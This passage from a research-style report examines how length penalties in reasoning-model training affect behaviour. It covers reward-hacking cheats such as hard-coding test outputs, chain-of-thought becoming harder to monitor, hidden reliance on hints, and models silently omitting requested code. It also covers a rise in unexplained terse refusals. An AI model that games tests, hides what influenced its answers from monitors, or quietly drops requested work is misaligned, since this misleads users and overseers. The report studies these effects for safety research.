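A direct test would be to train models on the same tasks, with the same known loophole, at several values of λ, including zero, and to vary the length of the cheat. *Countdown-Code* would suit this test because cheating there requires editing a file, and a simple comparison of files catches every case. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists exploits that its graders block, which could be used to design cheats of different lengths. Submitting the old code unchanged takes almost no tokens, while hard-coding the expected outputs of a public test suite with 200 cases would take 4,000 tokens at 20 tokens per case.

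GRPO's arithmetic gives a testable prediction of the advantage a successful cheat receives under a correctness-conditioned length penalty. The table shows this advantage for a group of 16 rollouts in which one cheats successfully and every honest attempt has 3,000 tokens.

| Honest attempts | λ | Cheat of 300 tokens | Cheat of 3,000 | Cheat of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
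| All pass | 0.0001 | +3.87 | 0 | −3.87 |
| All fail | 0 | +3.87 | +3.87 | +3.87 |
| All fail | 0.0001 | +3.87 | +3.87 | +3.87 |

On problems that the model cannot solve, training reinforces the cheat with or without a length penalty. The penalty matters most on problems that the model solves reliably, where cheating would otherwise earn no extra reward. It strongly favours cheats that are shorter than the honest solution and strongly discourages longer ones. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a much smaller λ would have the same effect. The experiment should therefore include easy and hard problems, and some runs should skip the division. If a penalty also makes honest solutions fail more often on hard problems, it could indirectly increase cheating there, so the researchers would need to record the rate of honest success with the loophole closed.

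Such a test could show whether λ changes how often a small model uses a known exploit. It could not rule out exploits that nobody had planted or thought to count. For example, a test that tracked only length would have missed the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues found. Reading a sample of high-reward responses from every run would catch some of these exploits, but not those that readers also mistake for legitimate responses.

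The researchers would also have to separate a length penalty's effect on finding a cheat from its effect on repeating it. A model that writes less may be less likely to work out how the tests run, so a penalty could delay the discovery of a short cheat but make it spread faster once the model finds it. In half of the runs, the researchers could teach the starting model to cheat in about 1% of its responses, and in the other half they could leave it to find the loophole. If the penalty increased short cheats only in the runs where the model had been taught to cheat, its main effect would be on repetition. Each setting would need several runs, because one early discovery could decide the outcome of a run.

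## Behavioural tests of models trained to be brief

Accuracy benchmarks usually check only the final answer, so they can miss a model that skips part of the work, refuses a request without giving a reason, or hides what influenced its answer. To look for such changes, researchers train a model with a length penalty on one kind of task, usually mathematics, and then observe its behaviour on others. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models on competition mathematics with three kinds of length pressure. Every kind also shortened the models' reasoning on a revised version of the general-knowledge test MMLU.

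### One reward and its control

The widest range of behavioural tests comes from an informal two-week project in early 2026, in which two researchers trained Qwen3-4B and posted their results on an online forum. They used about 2,400 mathematics problems and the reward from Arora and Zanette, whose own runs had greatly reduced token use. This reward compares the length of each correct answer with that of the other correct rollouts for the same problem, and α sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 0.4, the researchers' usual setting, a correct answer earns 0.80 if its length is average, 0.65 if it is two standard deviations longer, and 0.95 if it is two standard deviations shorter.

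The control is the same training with α = 0. The researchers also saw no decline in AIME 2025 accuracy during training at α = 0.4, although they sampled only one answer per problem at each checkpoint.

### Skipped work

In the first test, the researchers gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors it contained. Before training, Qwen3-4B recited the text word by word, checked each word, and gave the right count in 94 of 100 attempts. After 100 steps of training at α = 0.4, it was right in 84. In eight of the 16 failures, it had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph and reported no errors. The other eight failures are close in number to the original model's six, so the quicker method accounts for most of the drop.

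A penalty could also have shortened the response by making the model leave out remarks while still reciting every word. But the recitation alone takes at least 2,500 tokens, so a much shorter response needs a different method. The model chose that method at the start of its reasoning.

Training can teach such a choice because every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a solution that opens with a quick method is short and correct, the update reinforces the opening words along with the rest. On mathematics problems with more than one valid method, this favours the quicker one. The model may then apply the same preference to a task where the quicker method misses errors.

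When the researchers told the penalised model to go step by step, it returned to checking individual words. It could therefore still use the careful method, but no longer did so by default. A user can't tell from a confident report of no errors that the instruction is necessary.

This comparison is limited because the 94% comes from the model before any training, not from the control. Practice on mathematics might have changed how the model reads a text even without a penalty. The ten-point difference is about 2.3 standard errors, which would be unusual by chance, but it comes from a single text.

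The second test did include the control. In each of its programming tasks, the model receives the code of a class (a group of related functions, called methods), turns one method into a standalone function, updates any code that refers to it, and returns the complete result. The researchers ran each task 50 times with the original model, the control, and their most compressed model, which they had trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and another 60 at α = 0.6.

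The compressed model's success rate dropped sharply on two of the tasks. The model wrote the new function correctly and began to copy out the class, but often stopped just before the place where the old method had been, leaving out the later methods, which needed no changes.

To test whether the model would also leave out code that needed changing, the researchers reordered the methods so that a later one referred to the moved function. Performance then recovered fully. The model could apparently still follow the task and write long code, but it left out text that only repeated what the user already had.

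The researchers consider this a mild form of laziness, since the model makes every essential change. That is fair if a programmer reads the output as a list of edits, but if a program overwrites the old file with it, the missing methods are lost. The user had also asked for the full code, so the response doesn't meet the request, though it doesn't exploit the test as the cheats in the previous section do. A second model that read the reasoning could not detect the omissions, because the reasoning never mentioned them.

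The training reward helps to explain why the model dropped copied text. The program checks the final answer to each mathematics problem, and the text before it is useful only if it helps the model reach that answer. Nothing in training showed the model that a user might need text that takes no thought to produce.

### Refusals and ordinary chat

The researchers also gave their models about 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception. A judge model sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, soft refusals with explanations, and terse hard refusals. The researchers expected a length penalty to favour full compliance and hard refusals because these are the shortest responses.

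Only hard refusals increased consistently. Judging by the researchers' margins of error, the hard-refusal rate rose by roughly 5 points in Qwen3-4B, 8 in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Arora and Zanette had trained, and 3 in an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Soft refusals fell in all three. The two kinds of compliance changed little, and the direction varied by model.

The penalty therefore did not make these models clearly more or less willing to help with fraud, but it changed how they refused. Without an explanation, someone whose request was legitimate but badly worded may not know what to correct. None of the training problems called for a refusal, so this is another habit the models carried over from mathematics.

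The researchers found almost no difference between the penalised model and the control on ordinary requests. They had a judge model compare the two models' answers to 100 single-turn prompts from WildBench, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The ratings were nearly the same for confident false statements, confused or contradictory passages, a hostile tone, and too much or too little information.

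A hundred prompts are enough to rule out a drastic change but not a modest one. If a fault appeared in 5% of the control's answers and 8% of the penalised model's, the test would probably not detect the difference. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a model more confident and less accurate, but they applied the penalty to general answers scored by a reward model. A penalty on mathematics may have less effect on how a model talks to people.

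### Less consistent answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found a change that cannot be detected from a single answer per question. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on 2,223 competition problems, using ThinkPrune's token limit, L1's requested length, or the group-relative penalty from Kimi k1.5. They then tested the models on seven decision tasks, such as predicting diabetes from a patient's measurements.

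For each case, other models tried to predict the trained model's answer to a similar case, first without its written reasoning and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

where *a* is the accuracy of the predictions. If the reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. In 11 of 15 combinations of model and length pressure, the gain was significantly lower after training. Olmo's fell from 38% to about 21% under L1, with reasoning about 70% shorter.

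The main cause was that the models' answers had become less consistent. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how often they matched the most common one. Across the 15 combinations, changes in this consistency had a correlation of 0.87 with changes in the gain, compared with 0.46 for changes in reasoning length.

The diabetes task shows the problem most clearly. Before training, Olmo answered yes for every patient whose glucose level was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After training with L1, when asked for 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. It still described glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and two patients with the same measurements could get different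 predictions.

Shorter reasoning did not always have this effect. With the group-relative penalty, Qwen3-8B shortened its reasoning by 65% and the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. On a task about bank marketing, L1 made Qwen3-4B-Thinking more consistent. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each trained model only with its original version. A control trained without length pressure would be especially useful here, since training on a narrow task could by itself change how a model judges patients.

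### Admitting an influence

Researchers disagree about whether a model trained with a length penalty is less likely to report what influenced its answer. To test this, they give a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, and count how often its written reasoning reports the hint's influence.

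Arora and Zanette ran such a test on their DeepSeek models and found that admissions became less common with a length penalty. The two researchers who wrote the forum post used about 5,000 MMLU questions with several kinds of hint, and found that admissions became more common in Qwen3-4B, the Nemotron model, and the same 7-billion-parameter models that Arora and Zanette had tested. The rate rose with the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps.

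The studies tested some of the same models, so differences in training cannot explain the whole disagreement. Much of it comes from how the studies define an admission. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention of the hint counted. In the forum study, a judge model counted an admission only if the reasoning relied on the hint. If a model mentioned the professor's view, wrote that it had to think for itself, and then chose the professor's answer, Arora and Zanette would count an admission but the forum study would not.

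The two measures can move in opposite directions, as in this made-up set of 100 responses that follow a hint.

| Reasoning | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint and relies on it | 30 | 45 |
| Mentions the hint but does not rely on it | 50 | 15 |
| Does not mention the hint | 20 | 40 |

In this example, the share of cases in which the model mentions the hint falls from 80% to 60%, while the share in which it relies on the hint rises from 30% to 45%. The only reasoning that becomes less common is reasoning that mentions the hint without relying on it.

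The rates also differed quite a bit depending on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt. When the forum researchers switched to the keyword search and tried several positions, their results matched Arora and Zanette's within the margin of error for all but one of the models. The forum researchers' own tests mostly put the hint in the middle of the question, where it changed the most answers.

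Whether a model says it relied on the hint is a better measure of admission than whether it mentions the hint, because a reader who sees the model mention the hint and dismiss it will think the hint had no effect. This stricter measure can be unfair to a model that answers inconsistently, since it will sometimes switch to the hinted option by chance and have no influence to admit.

The increase may have occurred because short responses already acknowledged the hint more often before training, and the penalty made short responses more common. To check this, the forum researchers applied the original model's rate of acknowledgement at each length to the lengths that the penalised model produced. This accounted for about 41% of the increase under the strongest penalty. The rest came from responses of the same length acknowledging the hint more often than before, and the researchers could not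 find out why.

They also asked the models whether the hint had been a significant input, and repeated the question in a negative form to offset any habit of answering yes. Where the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely to report using it. This held even when the researchers gave the penalised model the original model's reasoning, so the result does not depend only on differences in the reasoning text.

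Other experiments suggest the opposite, and whether a study measures mention or reliance does not fully explain the difference. In *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*, Little (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B with length penalties. Misleading hints swayed the models about as often as before, but the models mentioned the hints much less often in their reasoning, and a monitor model traced fewer answers back to them.

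Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that results varied by task. When a model adjusted its advice to a user's views, its reasoning usually still revealed this, even when it was up to 70% shorter. Results were worse on medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain answer, at the smallest length budget of 512 tokens. Among responses that gave the cued answer, the share in which Qwen3-8B appeared to ignore the cue rose from 6% to 40%. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the share that mentioned the cue as if it merely confirmed a medical argument rose from 11% to 37%, and a keyword search would count those mentions as admissions.

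The difference may arise because L1 puts the budget into the prompt, so its model is told to be brief during the test, while the forum study's models were not. Comparing the two penalties on the same questions, with the same hint position and judge, would show whether this matters.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect that written reasoning will become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that limits on the length of this reasoning give models an incentive to reason less.

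### What tests of this size can detect

The forum study and the experiments by Lewis-Lim and colleagues used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models might be better at recognising when a task needs the long method, or at finding shortcuts that nobody notices. Both groups also trained small sets of added weights instead of the whole model, which may limit how much their models' behaviour can change.

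The tests of skipped work cover very few tasks. The forum researchers picked two examples to study closely, which helps explain how a failure happens but gives a poor estimate of how common it is. Even for the spelling text, researchers would need about 150 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 94% to 84%.

Judge models scored the refusals, chat answers and admissions, and the judges could make different errors on long and short responses. The post is also an informal publication. But the researchers released their trained models and the responses from the hint test, so others can have people or different judge models score those responses.

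Despite these limits, the tests revealed faults that a mathematics benchmark could not. The model that miscounted spelling errors had kept its accuracy on AIME 2025, so a developer who looked only at that score and the token count would have considered the training a success. Accuracy fell on the programming tasks, but the score alone would have suggested that the model had become worse at programming. The researchers had to read the output and reorder the methods to learn that it was leaving out unchanged code.

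A developer can look for similar faults by testing whether the model still writes text that users need but the training reward never checked for, such as complete files, every row of a long table, and warnings that accompany a correct answer.

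## What developers report about released models

Companies' technical reports describe how they use length penalties on released models, which are much larger than those in the behavioural tests. The reports rarely compare these models with ones trained the same way without the penalty, so they are better evidence of how developers use the penalty than of its effects.

### A penalty that starts late

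The group-relative penalty in several of the experiments above comes from *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report on its reasoning model. The length term falls from +½ for the shortest response to a problem to −½ for the longest. A correct answer gets this term added to its reward for correctness, while a wrong answer gets it only when it is negative. Moonshot multiplies the term by a weight, and if that weight is below 2, every correct answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one.

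The formula still favours shorter answers when every answer is wrong. For example, with a weight of 1, four wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens receive rewards of 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5. Moonshot's algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, which gives advantages of +0.17, +0.17, 0 and −0.33. The update therefore makes the two shortest answers more likely and the longest less likely.

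In preliminary experiments, Moonshot's researchers found that the penalty could slow early training. They therefore trained without it at first, then switched it on and kept it constant for the rest of the run. They don't say how large the slowdown was or what caused it. One possible cause is how the penalty treats wrong answers, which are more common early in training. Yuan and colleagues later found that the same penalty made training on logic puzzles unstable when they applied it from the start.

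Moonshot had good reason to protect long responses. As its researchers trained a smaller internal model, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by about 3.4 points for every additional 1,000 tokens in its average response. The model was also learning in other ways, so this figure probably overstates the effect of the extra length.

The developers also wanted the model to learn from its mistakes within a response. They left out a value function, a component that predicts success from a partial response, partly because it would punish a wrong step even if the model later recovered from it. A length penalty partly restores that punishment, since a correct answer with a 1,000-token detour gets a lower reward than one without it. The report's conclusion lists reducing overthinking without hurting exploration as future work.

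The algorithm's KL term gives long responses little lasting protection from the length penalty. Moonshot resets the reference policy to the current model at the start of each iteration, so the term limits how far the policy moves in one iteration but not over the whole run. Suppose the longer of two correct answers receives a lower reward because of its length, and the difference is 0.3 times the KL coefficient. If each iteration reached its optimum, the odds of the model producing the longer answer rather than the shorter one would fall to 74% of their starting value after one iteration and to 5% after ten.

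### A separate short model

Moonshot also trained a short version of Kimi k1.5. It chose a model from the main training that balanced accuracy and length well, then trained it further with the length penalty and a much lower limit on response length. The short version scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens, about 17 points below the long version's 77.5%. On MATH500, an easier test, it scored 94.6%, less than 2 points below the long version's 96.2%.

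The extra phase saved tokens more efficiently than three alternatives: averaging the weights of a long and a short model, fine-tuning on the shortest correct answers, and training on pairs of short and long answers. But Moonshot introduced the penalty and the reduced length limit together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Moonshot's choice of training problems also makes it harder to game a length penalty by guessing. A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question in a few tokens, and with four options it will be right a quarter of the time. Moonshot excluded such questions, along with true-or-false ones. For other general questions, it asked a model to guess without any written reasoning and removed the question if any of eight guesses was correct. If each guess is independent and has a 25% chance of being right, this filter removes the question 90%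 of the time. At 5% per guess, it removes only 34%. Moonshot introduced the filter to prevent reward hacking in general, but it is especially relevant when short answers receive higher rewards, because that increases the incentive to guess.

### A warning near the limit

*Magistral* (2025), the report on the first reasoning models from the French company Mistral, describes a much milder penalty. It applies only when a response approaches the maximum length:

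$$\text{penalty} = 0.1 \times \frac{L - (L_{\text{limit}} - W)}{W}$$

where *W* is the width of the zone before the limit. Shorter responses lose nothing, and the penalty never exceeds 0.1. If the limit were 16,000 tokens and the zone 4,000, a response of 14,000 tokens would lose 0.05 and one of 12,000 would lose nothing.

A correct answer in the right format earns 1, or 0.9 if it ends at the limit. A response that reaches the limit before it finishes its reasoning fails the format check and earns nothing for correctness. Most of the pressure to keep responses short therefore comes from the limit, and the penalty makes the approach to it less abrupt. Below the penalty zone, correct answers earn the same reward whatever their length, so the model can keep both long and short ways of solving a problem.

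Mistral's prompt told the model to be "as casual and as long as you want" in its reasoning until it was confident of a correct answer. The researchers report that this wording raised the model's entropy and so improved exploration.

That remark is weak evidence that length itself helps exploration. The instruction asks for writing that is both casual and long, and casual writing may be less predictable than formal writing at any length. Token entropy can also rise because the wording varies more, even if the model tries no new solution methods. Mistral also managed entropy by adjusting the upper clipping limit between 26% and 28% during training. To isolate the effect of length, Mistral would have to compare prompts that differ only in the invitation to write at length, and count the problems solved in many attempts.

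### Alternating phases

According to published summaries of *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained this later model with a different method, called Toggle, which alternates between phases with a token budget and phases without one. Toggle reportedly cut output tokens by 25% to 30% with little effect on performance. The stated reason for alternating is that a model trained only under a budget can fit too closely to short responses and then fail to benefit when a user allows it more tokens.

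Alternation could prevent this. For example, suppose the budget truncates all but short answers and the two kinds of phase are equally long. A long correct answer then earns 0 in the phases with the budget and 1 in the others.

| Problem | Answer | Chance of being right | Reward, budget always on | Average reward, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Short | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Easy | Long | 92% | 0 | 0.46 |
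| Hard | Short | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hard | Long | 60% | 0 | 0.30 |

When the budget always applies, the short answer gets more reward on both problems. With alternating phases, the short answer still gets more reward on the easy problem, but the long answer gets more on the hard one. The model therefore saves tokens on easy problems, where they add little, and keeps practising long reasoning on hard ones.

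However, a constant reward that gave half credit to long correct answers would produce the same averages. Alternation differs from it only because the policy changes during each phase. A long phase without a budget might let the model discover new solutions, which the next budgeted phase could shorten. But if the budgeted phase lasted too long, the model might stop producing long answers before the budget was lifted. A control with half credit throughout would show whether alternation itself helps.

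The two schedules guard against different problems with a constant penalty. Moonshot delayed the penalty in Kimi k1.5 to protect early learning, and switched it on and off in Kimi K2.5 so that the model could still use longer reasoning later. These choices show that Moonshot's researchers considered both problems serious enough to complicate the training, but not how large the problems were.

### DeepSeek-V3.2 and Speciale

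*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison at this scale. DeepSeek trained the standard model with a length penalty on reasoning tasks and on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and trained an experimental variant, Speciale, with a weaker penalty. DeepSeek says it put stricter limits on the standard model to reduce cost and delay for users. In its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2025) presented the standard model as the one for daily use and offered Speciale only to developers through its programming interface.

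The table compares their accuracy and average output length on seven tests. The last column gives the gain in accuracy per extra token.

| Benchmark | Standard | Speciale | Points gained per extra 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1%, 16,000 | 96.0%, 23,000 | 0.4 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5%, 19,000 | 99.2%, 27,000 | 0.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 90.2%, 18,000 | 94.4%, 25,000 | 0.6 |
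| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3%, 27,000 | 84.5%, 45,000 | 0.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3%, 16,000 | 88.7%, 27,000 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 82.4%, 7,000 | 85.7%, 16,000 | 0.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1%, 21,000 | 30.6%, 35,000 | 0.4 |

HMMT is a student mathematics tournament, IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains difficult questions from many subjects. On average, the standard model used 37% fewer tokens than Speciale and scored 4.9 points lower. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, the standard model was rated 2,386 and used 42,000 tokens per problem, while Speciale was rated 2,701 and used 77,000.

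If the extra tokens caused the whole gain, a linear penalty above about 0.000008 per token would give more reward to the standard model's shorter answers on all seven tests. This threshold is less than a tenth of the λ = 0.0001 in the earlier examples. When answers are this long, even a very small coefficient can determine whether a model keeps its longest reasoning.

Speciale and the standard model differed in more than the length penalty. DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning tasks, but also trained the standard model on agent tasks and human preferences. Speciale's training also included an extra dataset and a separate reward for mathematical proofs. Either change could have raised its scores or lengthened its answers. In one passage, DeepSeek attributes the improvement to removing the length restriction, though it says elsewhere that it only reduced the penalty. Training a third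 model with Speciale's data and rewards but the standard model's penalty would better isolate the penalty's effect.

A weaker penalty probably explains part of the difference in length, since Speciale wrote more on every test, including science questions very different from mathematical proofs. It is harder to say how much of the accuracy came from the extra text. The comparison covers only scores and token counts, so it doesn't show whether the stronger penalty changed the rate of cheating or the variety of solutions.

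Even with the penalty, the standard model verified its work too many times in DeepSeek's tests of tool use. Its responses often exceeded its limit of 128,000 tokens, which lowered its scores. DeepSeek notes that training had not included the environments used in these tests, so brevity learned on one set of agent tasks may not have carried over to another.

For one programming olympiad, DeepSeek generated 500 solutions per problem with Speciale, discarded those that failed the sample tests or broke other rules, and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. It won a gold medal, relying on many attempts as well as long ones. DeepSeek did not compare selecting by length with another rule, such as choosing at random, so the result doesn't show that longer reasoning identified better solutions.

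Ordinary GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Moonshot, Mistral and DeepSeek, the three developers whose reports describe the algorithm in full, omit this division, though Mistral rescales the advantages over a larger batch. Without the division, a small length penalty stays small even when every answer to a problem is correct, and its coefficient still controls the size of its effect. Experiments that include the division may therefore overstate what a mild penalty would do in these companies' training.

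### Making long responses cheaper

Developers also reduce the delay from long responses without penalising length. Moonshot limits how much of a response the model generates in one training iteration. The system saves unfinished responses and continues them in the next iteration, so the others don't have to wait. Mistral keeps its generation hardware running continuously and updates the model while responses are still in progress. Its longest responses could take five times as long as its shortest. Both designs remove much of the delay that long responses cause in synchronous training, which is one reason to penalise length.

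DeepSeek reduced the computation needed for each token in a long response. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small component picks out the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, and the main calculation uses only those. At a length of 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6% of the total. The small component still has to score every earlier token, but scoring a token takes much less computation than including it in the main calculation.

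DeepSeek also saved tokens by keeping the model's reasoning in context for longer. An earlier method discarded the reasoning whenever a new message arrived, even if the message was only a tool result, so the model had to work through the problem again after each tool call. DeepSeek now keeps the reasoning until the user sends a new message, which can shorten the total output considerably without changing the reward.

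### What token savings show about closed models

Companies that keep their training methods private still advertise token efficiency, as OpenAI does for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but these claims don't show whether the efficiency came from a length penalty.

A claim is even less informative when it gives a lower cost instead of a token count. Suppose a new model costs 40% less to run than the old one, and its prices per token are 20% lower. If the mix of charges stays the same, the number of tokens must have fallen by a quarter:

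$$\frac{1 - 0.40}{1 - 0.20} = 0.75$$

The mix of charges often changes, though. Suppose an old bill of $100 was half for input and half for output. The lower prices alone would reduce it to $80, with $40 for each. For the bill to fall by another quarter, to $60, with the same input, the model would have to write half as many tokens as before. The bill would also be $60 if the model wrote exactly as much as before but a discount on reused input cut the input charge from $40 to $20.

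Even a measured fall in output has several possible causes. A more capable model may need fewer attempts. The software around the model may make fewer tool calls or, as in DeepSeek's case, save it from repeating its reasoning. A new way of dividing text into tokens can change the token count of the same text. Benchmark results in *DeepSeek-V3.2* illustrate the effect of capability. On the seven tests in the table, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 84.2% with about 14,300 tokens, making it more accurate and briefer than either DeepSeek model. These results are not enough to determine which of the three models had the strongest length penalty.

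### Effort settings

The user may also have chosen a shorter response. Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. A user can raise the setting for a hard problem, whereas a length penalty in training changes the model for everyone. A developer could teach a model to obey the setting by making the length penalty stronger at low effort. But a company can also reduce average token use by lowering the default setting, without retraining the model.

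In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested the effort settings of gpt-oss, two open OpenAI models with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. They let the model finish a question at low or medium effort, then stopped a high-effort attempt at the same question after the same number of tokens and recorded its most probable answer. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate.

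Low effort helped mainly because the model settled on an answer sooner, which is useful only under a deadline. The high-effort attempt was usually still in progress when it was stopped. When neither attempt had finished, the differences were smaller and went in both directions. High effort could also reach a higher final accuracy if it had time to finish, so the results don't mean that low effort produces better reasoning.

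An instruction in the prompt can also shorten responses. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to be concise and announced a token limit, which shortened its typical reasoning by 12% to 17%. The size of the limit made little difference. When they raised the announced limit from 512 tokens to 16,384, median length on GPQA rose only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925.

A different instruction, to be concise and reach a usable answer early, worked better under a tight token limit. On 500 MMLU-Pro questions, it cut median reasoning from 1,083 tokens to 679. When Carlon and colleagues stopped every attempt at 512 tokens, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the gain was 1 point and could have been due to chance. The model's weights didn't change, so a company could shorten reasoning by this much by changing only the instructions it sends with each request.

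A fair comparison of two closed models would give both the same instructions and test every effort setting, with a token limit high enough for the longest responses to finish. If the new model matched the old one's accuracy with fewer tokens at every setting, users would know it was more efficient. To learn whether a length penalty was responsible, they would still need the developer to disclose how it trained the model and publish results for a version trained without the penalty.
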